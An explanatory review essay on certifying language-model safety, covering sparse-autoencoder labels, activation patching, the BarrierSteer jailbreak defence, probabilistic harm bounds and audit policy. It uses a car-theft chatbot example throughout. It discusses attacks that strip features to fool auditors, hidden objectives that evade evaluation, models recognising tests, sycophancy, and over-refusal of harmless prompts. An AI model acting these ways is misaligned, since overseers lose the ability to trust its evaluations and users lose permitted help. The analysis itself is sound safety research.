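| A | 5 to 7 | B | Yes |
| B | 3 to 6 | A and C | No |
| C | 1 to 4 | A and B | No |

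Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number of guaranteed features mainly to GPT-2's own sensitivity to rewording. That is plausible given the 21% figure, but the test is also pessimistic. It assumes that every competing feature is at its highest value while the feature in question is at its lowest, though there may be no single activation that produces all of these values.

A small $\delta$ also does not show that the labels are correct. If someone swapped the labels "theft" and "parking", the autoencoder would reconstruct the activations exactly as before and $\delta$ would not change. The developer needs separate evidence that the feature labelled "theft" responds to theft.

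### Coverage

One of Ladner and Althoff's examples uses the sentence "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online." In Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight most active features at the word "culture" had biological labels. The attack removed all four and left only three of the original eight. An auditor who relied on the labels might have approved the request.

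The paper's opening figure presents this as the effect of a synonym, but the search ran over a region that contains the activations for the reworded sentences and every mixture of them, and a mixture need not correspond to any sentence. The example shows that no certificate could cover the whole region, but it doesn't show that a user could type something with this effect.

The certified regions can also be too small. The verifier can't yet follow a set of inputs through a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff build a separate region at each layer from the activations of sample sentences. A sentence they didn't sample might produce activations outside these regions. To rule this out, they propose checking the blocks one at a time and proving that each block's possible outputs all lie inside the region already checked for the next block. If a block's outputs can range from −5 to 5 but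 the next check covers only −1 to 1, the certificate doesn't cover an activation of 3. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the current regions are about five times too small for this proof.

Developers can also compare the certified set with actual use. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, suggest using logs to measure what share of requests falls within the declared scope of a deployment. If 99% of a million requests do, the certificate does not cover the other 10,000, and attempts to misuse the chatbot are probably overrepresented among them.

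Coverage of the paths that produce a behaviour is harder to measure. Researchers often use activation patching, in which they replace some of a model's activations with those from another run and see how the output changes. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list the assumptions needed to treat such a result as a causal explanation. One is that the components under study account for every path that produces the behaviour. Another is that the patch doesn't switch on a parallel path that is normally dormant.

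Both assumptions can fail. Lin and Liu describe work by Makelov and colleagues in which patching the direction that seemed to carry a feature changed the behaviour as expected. But activating a perpendicular direction in the same space had the same effect, so the result did not show that the model normally uses the direction the researchers picked. In the car example, the theft feature might control refusals of direct questions while a different route handles requests for a short story about a break-in.

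A list of features can also have gaps. According to Lin and Liu, Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on one model and found that the smaller one lacked about a third of the larger one's features. A check for dangerous features that used the smaller autoencoder's list would miss any that appear only in the larger one's. Ladner and Althoff accept that a faithful stand-in need not be complete, and add that an error that stays large despite training is a sign of too few features.

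### Readout and decoding

A model can detect a hazard internally and still produce the wrong output. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study by Basu and colleagues that found a 53-percentage-point gap between how well a model's internal representations revealed hazards and how well its outputs dealt with them. If the chatbot had such a gap, its replies could be unsafe even if its theft feature were accurate.

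*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of the same name that is meant to make a language model's internal state control its output. The method uses small neural networks trained to classify the model's activations at layer 20 as safe or unsafe. The paper calls each classifier a barrier function, a term from control theory for a function that marks the boundary of a safe region. A classifier gives the activations $h$ a score $b(h)$, where $b(h) \ge 0$ means safe.

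As the model writes, its activations move from $h_{t-1}$ to $h_t$. If the new state breaks the safety condition, *BarrierSteer* replaces this movement with the closest alternative $u$ that satisfies

$$\nabla b(h_t) \cdot u + \alpha\, b(h_t) \ge 0$$

Here $\nabla b(h_t)$ points in the direction that raises the score fastest, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. A formula gives the correction directly, so each one takes only 2.4 milliseconds on the smallest model tested. The method combines several classifiers using a smooth function that never exceeds their lowest score, so if the combined score is at least zero, every classifier's score is too.

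The accompanying theorem assumes that the activations move in a locally simple way, and it proves only that a violation shrinks at a rate set by $\alpha$. At the default $\alpha = 0.01$, a state with a score of −1 need only reach about −0.99 in one step. Tran and colleagues confirm that a single correction may leave the state outside the safe region.

The experimental results are much stronger than the theorem. The team trained the classifiers on replies to 320 harmful requests, using nine kinds of attack, and tested them on 80 other requests. They also ran an adaptive attack, which was not used in training and optimises its prompts against the defended model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

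| Model | Nine standard attacks, undefended | With *BarrierSteer* | Adaptive attack, undefended | With *BarrierSteer* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 19.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 24.8% |

The model that resisted every standard attack did worst against the adaptive one. On Gemma, the adaptive result varied widely across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. These are good results for a lightweight extra defence, but the 0.0% plainly does not hold for all inputs.

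Stronger steering makes a model less useful. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.3 on Qwen cut the adaptive attack's success rate to 1.3%, but the model refused 70% of the harmless prompts in a test of over-refusal, compared with 28% without *BarrierSteer*. Even at the default setting, Qwen's accuracy on school-level maths problems fell from 24.9% to 13.0%, although the paper describes usefulness as largely preserved. The other three models lost much less or nothing.

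Tran and colleagues state that the method gives no worst-case guarantee about text. Even if the classifier scores a hidden state as safe, the later layers and decoding can turn it into unsafe text. They call this the "latent–semantic safety gap". They also point out that a classifier trained on finite data can't certify every possible state.

A successful attack alone doesn't show which premise failed. The classifier may have scored a dangerous state as safe, the state may actually have been safe at layer 20 with the harm arising later, or the correction may have been too weak to reach the safe region. Recording the classifier's score at every token of a successful attack would separate the third case from the other two.

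The classifier may be unreliable because of how its data is labelled. Tran and colleagues label whole replies and give each token's activations the label of the reply it belongs to. A harmless opening such as "Here is some background" is therefore labelled unsafe if the reply later turns harmful.

### Bounds that don't depend on the internal evidence

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, also use a direction in activation space, but the validity of their result doesn't depend on it. They fix one prompt and ask how likely the model is to give a harmful reply. The possible replies form a tree in which each branch adds a token. The model assigns every token a probability, so the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities along its path.

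Adding up all the harmful replies would give the exact answer, but the tree is far too large. Nazeri and colleagues therefore explore part of it and add up only the harmful replies they find. Suppose they find a harmful reply that starts with a token of probability 0.01 and continues with one of probability 0.1, and a second harmful reply with probability 0.0004. The model gives a harmful reply with probability at least

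$$0.01 \times 0.1 + 0.0004 = 0.0014$$

The program uses the internal evidence to choose where to search. The team subtracts the average activation for harmless replies from the average for harmful ones, and the program favours fairly probable branches whose activations point in the resulting direction. If the direction is unrelated to harm, the search will find fewer harmful replies and the bound will be lower but still valid.

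The guarantee rests on four other things:

- The token probabilities must be those of the deployed decoding settings.
- The safety oracle, a procedure that labels text as harmful or harmless, must be right.
- A reply with a harmful beginning must count as harmful however it continues.
- The program must count each branch only once.

The printed pseudocode for the last phase of the search omits a step that removes a branch after counting it. Without that step, an implementation could add the same reply twice and overstate the bound.

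This is a lower bound on harm, so it can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. To get an upper bound, the team samples replies and applies a standard confidence interval. In one experiment, they asked Llama 3.2 3B for Python packages for hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi. At a temperature of 1.0, with a choice among the 20 likeliest tokens at each step, the two methods put the probability of a flagged reply between 0.00000004 and 0.092. The upper bound holds with 95% confidence.

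If the specification forbids such replies altogether, the lower bound shows that the model violates it, even though ordinary sampling found no violation. If it allows one harmful reply in a million, the bounds don't show whether the model complies, because the permitted rate lies between them. Nazeri and colleagues conclude from their harmful samples that the model can't be certified for safety, but this is right only if the specification allows no harmful replies.

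### Harmlessness of permitted outputs

The oracle in the Wi-Fi experiment flags any reply that names one of three programs. One flagged reply warns that hacking someone's Wi-Fi is illegal and then names Scapy as a package for network-related tasks. A reply that gave working instructions without naming any of the three programs would pass. The mathematics is sound for the word list, but the resulting number is useful only to the extent that the list separates harmful replies from harmless ones.

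*BarrierSteer* has a milder form of the same problem. A trained classifier judged the replies, so a success rate of 0.0% means that the classifier flagged none of them.

Human judges are also fallible. Konrad and colleagues cite research by Wen and colleagues showing that training on human feedback can make wrong answers to complex questions more convincing to the people who rate them. Expert approval of a sample of permitted outputs therefore gives this premise some support, but less when the errors are hard for experts to see.

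A specification can also permit harm even when the model obeys it perfectly. The chatbot is allowed to answer "How do I get into my locked car?" because owners need help, but a thief can ask the same question and use the answer to steal a car. No measurement of the theft feature can fix this, because the fault is in the rule. Permitted answers that are harmless separately might also be harmful together, for example if one thief asks about the alarm, the door and the ignition in three conversations.

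### The deployed system

A certificate applies only to the system the developer checked, and small changes to that system can matter. For example, a bound computed at one temperature does not apply at another. In another experiment with a single model and prompt, Nazeri and colleagues computed a lower bound of about $4 \times 10^{-34}$ at a temperature of 0.4 and $2 \times 10^{-14}$ at 1.0, though some of that difference may come from which branches the search reached.

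Changing the system prompt alone can hide a trained goal from a probe, as it did in the model that favoured Bird Labs for enterprise customers only. Rounding the weights can also change a model's outputs. If a developer has proved that the outputs tolerate small weight changes up to some limit, the certificate can state that limit as an assumption and still hold after any rounding within it.

New tools change what a model's output can do. While the chatbot only writes text, its worst reply is a set of instructions, but if the developer connects it to a service that unlocks cars remotely, a short command could open one. The certificate for the text-only version does not cover that command, even though the weights are identical.

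Konrad and colleagues conclude that approval should apply to a particular deployment rather than to a model. When a developer releases a model freely, many organisations put it to different uses, and each use would need its own approval. Deployed systems also change after approval. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model sycophantic. Monitoring after release can catch such changes, but it is often missing even in medicine. One review that Konrad and colleagues cite found a prospective surveillance study in only 9.0% of the documents for AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration.

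### A sample certificate

Suppose the developer plans a three-month pilot of the car chatbot and writes the following certificate.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chatbot will not help anyone break into a car during the pilot |
| Passed check | The theft feature is above its threshold throughout the certified region |
| Certified residual risk | 0.1% chance of at least one harmful reply, if all the premises hold |
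| Measurement | The autoencoder's error is too small to push the feature over the threshold |
| Coverage | Every break-in request in the pilot falls in the region, and no path bypasses the feature |
| Readout | An active feature leads to refusal, except for the 0.1% |
| Harmlessness | Replies that the rule permits don't help thieves |
| Deployment | The pilot uses the checked weights, precision, temperature, prompts and tools |

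Suppose also that reviewers give each of the five premises a 2% chance of being false. Harm can occur if the certified risk materialises or if a premise is false, and the probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. So

$$P(\text{harm}) \le 0.001 + 5 \times 0.02 = 0.101$$

The bound is 10.1%, and the premises account for 10 of those percentage points. Improving the proof hardly helps, while improving the premises helps a lot:

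| Change | Bound |
|---|---|
| None | 10.1% |
| Certified risk falls from 0.1% to 0.01% | 10.01% |
| One premise's chance of failure falls from 2% to 1% | 9.1% |
| Every premise's chance of failure falls to 0.2% | 1.1% |

The calculation doesn't assume that the premises fail independently. If they did, the bound would be slightly lower, at about 9.7%, and if they always failed together, it would be about 2.1%. The 10.1% figure is a limit, not a forecast, because a false premise removes the guarantee without making harm certain. For example, the chatbot might refuse every thief even if the theft feature plays no part in its refusals.

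The 2% figures are the weakest part of the certificate. By the calculation used for a probe's miss rate, supporting one of them with 95% confidence would require 149 earlier certificates of the same kind in which that premise always held. Certificates for language models are too new to have such a record, so the figures would have to come from expert judgement. Stating them is still better than reporting only the 0.1%, which implicitly treats all five as zero.

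### Proposals for what to require

Researchers disagree about how much internal evidence regulators should ask for. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that laws and guidelines increasingly presume evidence that testing can't supply. For example, good test results can't rule out an objective that a model hides during an evaluation.

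They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence doesn't support inferring the claim from it. A fragile claim may still be true. They inventoried 21 laws, guidelines and related frameworks, and compared the model access each one seems to presume with the access outside evaluators usually get. They call the difference the "audit gap", and all seven cases they examine closely have one. One of these is California's SB-53, which kept the language about catastrophic risk from an earlier bill, SB-1047, but dropped its requirement for third-party safety determinations.

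Their position is narrower than the title suggests. They consider behavioural tests sufficient for claims about bias, robustness within stated limits, and whether a model has a given capability. They think only claims that something is absent, such as deception or a hidden objective, need internal evidence. They also concede that mechanistic interpretability is "not yet mature enough to close that gap on its own". They propose that laws limit the weight given to behavioural evidence, and that developers add linear probes, activation patching, and comparisons of a model before and after training to their voluntary pre-deployment testing.

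The argument about hidden objectives is sound for any model that might recognise a test, but it shows only that something besides testing is necessary. It doesn't show that probes or patching supply what testing lacks, and both methods depend on the premises about measurement and coverage. Seth and Sankarapu cite a game in which teams with interpretability tools did better at uncovering hidden objectives than a team without them. By their description, the losing team also lacked access to data, so the comparison can't show how much the tools contributed.

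*The Open-Box Fallacy* argues against requiring an explanation of a model's internals before deployment. Konrad and colleagues argue that such an explanation is unnecessary if people can check the outputs independently, and insufficient if nobody limits the system's use, monitors it, answers for its errors, hears appeals or can withdraw it. Hospitals authorise surgeons on the basis of exams, supervised practice and outcomes, without a theory of how a surgeon's brain reaches decisions.

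They propose to report six components for each deployment:

- the share of real use that falls within the approved domain
- the strength of the checks on outputs
- monitoring after release
- a named party who is accountable
- a way for affected people to appeal
- a procedure for withdrawing approval

Each component scores 1 if it is present and well documented and 0 if not, and the overall score is the lowest of the six. A deployment with five of the six components would score 0 overall and not be approved, even though its average would be 0.83. Using the lowest score suits an argument that needs every one of its premises, since a strong proof about the readout can't make up for the wrong weights.

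The comparison with surgeons works best when errors are visible and limited. A hospital can suspend a surgeon after a bad outcome, which makes the next patient safer. Withdrawing a model's approval is much less useful if the first failure is a catastrophe, or if the model behaves well whenever it detects a test. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge the second difficulty, citing an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished evaluations from real use with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and humans scored 0.92.

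The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because they mostly discuss different claims. Konrad and colleagues discuss uses such as health care, credit and hiring, where people can often check or appeal a decision. Seth and Sankarapu are concerned with hidden objectives and loss of control, where the first visible error may come too late to correct. They mainly disagree about how many important risks leave time to observe an error and correct it.

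*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, an ICML 2026 machine-learning paper, sets out eight requirements for internal evidence. Some of these divide the work between domain experts, who define the safety properties, and technical auditors, who find and validate the relevant circuits (the parts of the network that produce a behaviour). The auditors must also translate their explanations into the experts' terms, with an estimate of coverage, and verify that any corrections last and have no harmful side effects. This division makes sense because an interpretability researcher is poorly placed to judge whether a permitted medical answer is harmless.

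The paper finds that current methods fail on two of the eight: locating circuits automatically in large models, and translating them faithfully with measured coverage. Ladner and Althoff's results fit the second finding. If an auditor can rely on only 2 or 3 of 20 features after a rewording, a report based on all 20 labels will overstate what the auditor knows.

Lin and Liu ask for less than any of these. They think a paper that makes a causal claim about a model's internals should disclose its identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence supports that claim. Researchers should say whether their claim is causal, name the strategy behind it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion changes if the assumptions fail. Economists already follow a similar norm, and although they still disagree, they now have stated assumptions to argue about.

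To show the need for disclosing assumptions, Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found no dedicated section on identification assumptions in any of them. Five of the ten treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else the claim required, and three did so in part. One person did the coding, and the sample was not random. Two coders then looked at 30 papers and again recorded no such section, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't establish what the full papers contain, as Lin and Liu partly acknowledge. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on the count, because a reader can't assess a causal claim without knowing the assumptions behind it.

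The same norm would improve a certificate with little extra work, especially the requirement to explain what still holds if an assumption fails. If the readout premise fails in the car example, the developer still knows that the chatbot represents the tested requests as theft, but no longer has grounds to say it will refuse them. If only the deployment premise fails, because someone changed the temperature, the measurement at layer 20 may still hold for the prompts themselves, and the developer can focus on rechecking the decoding.
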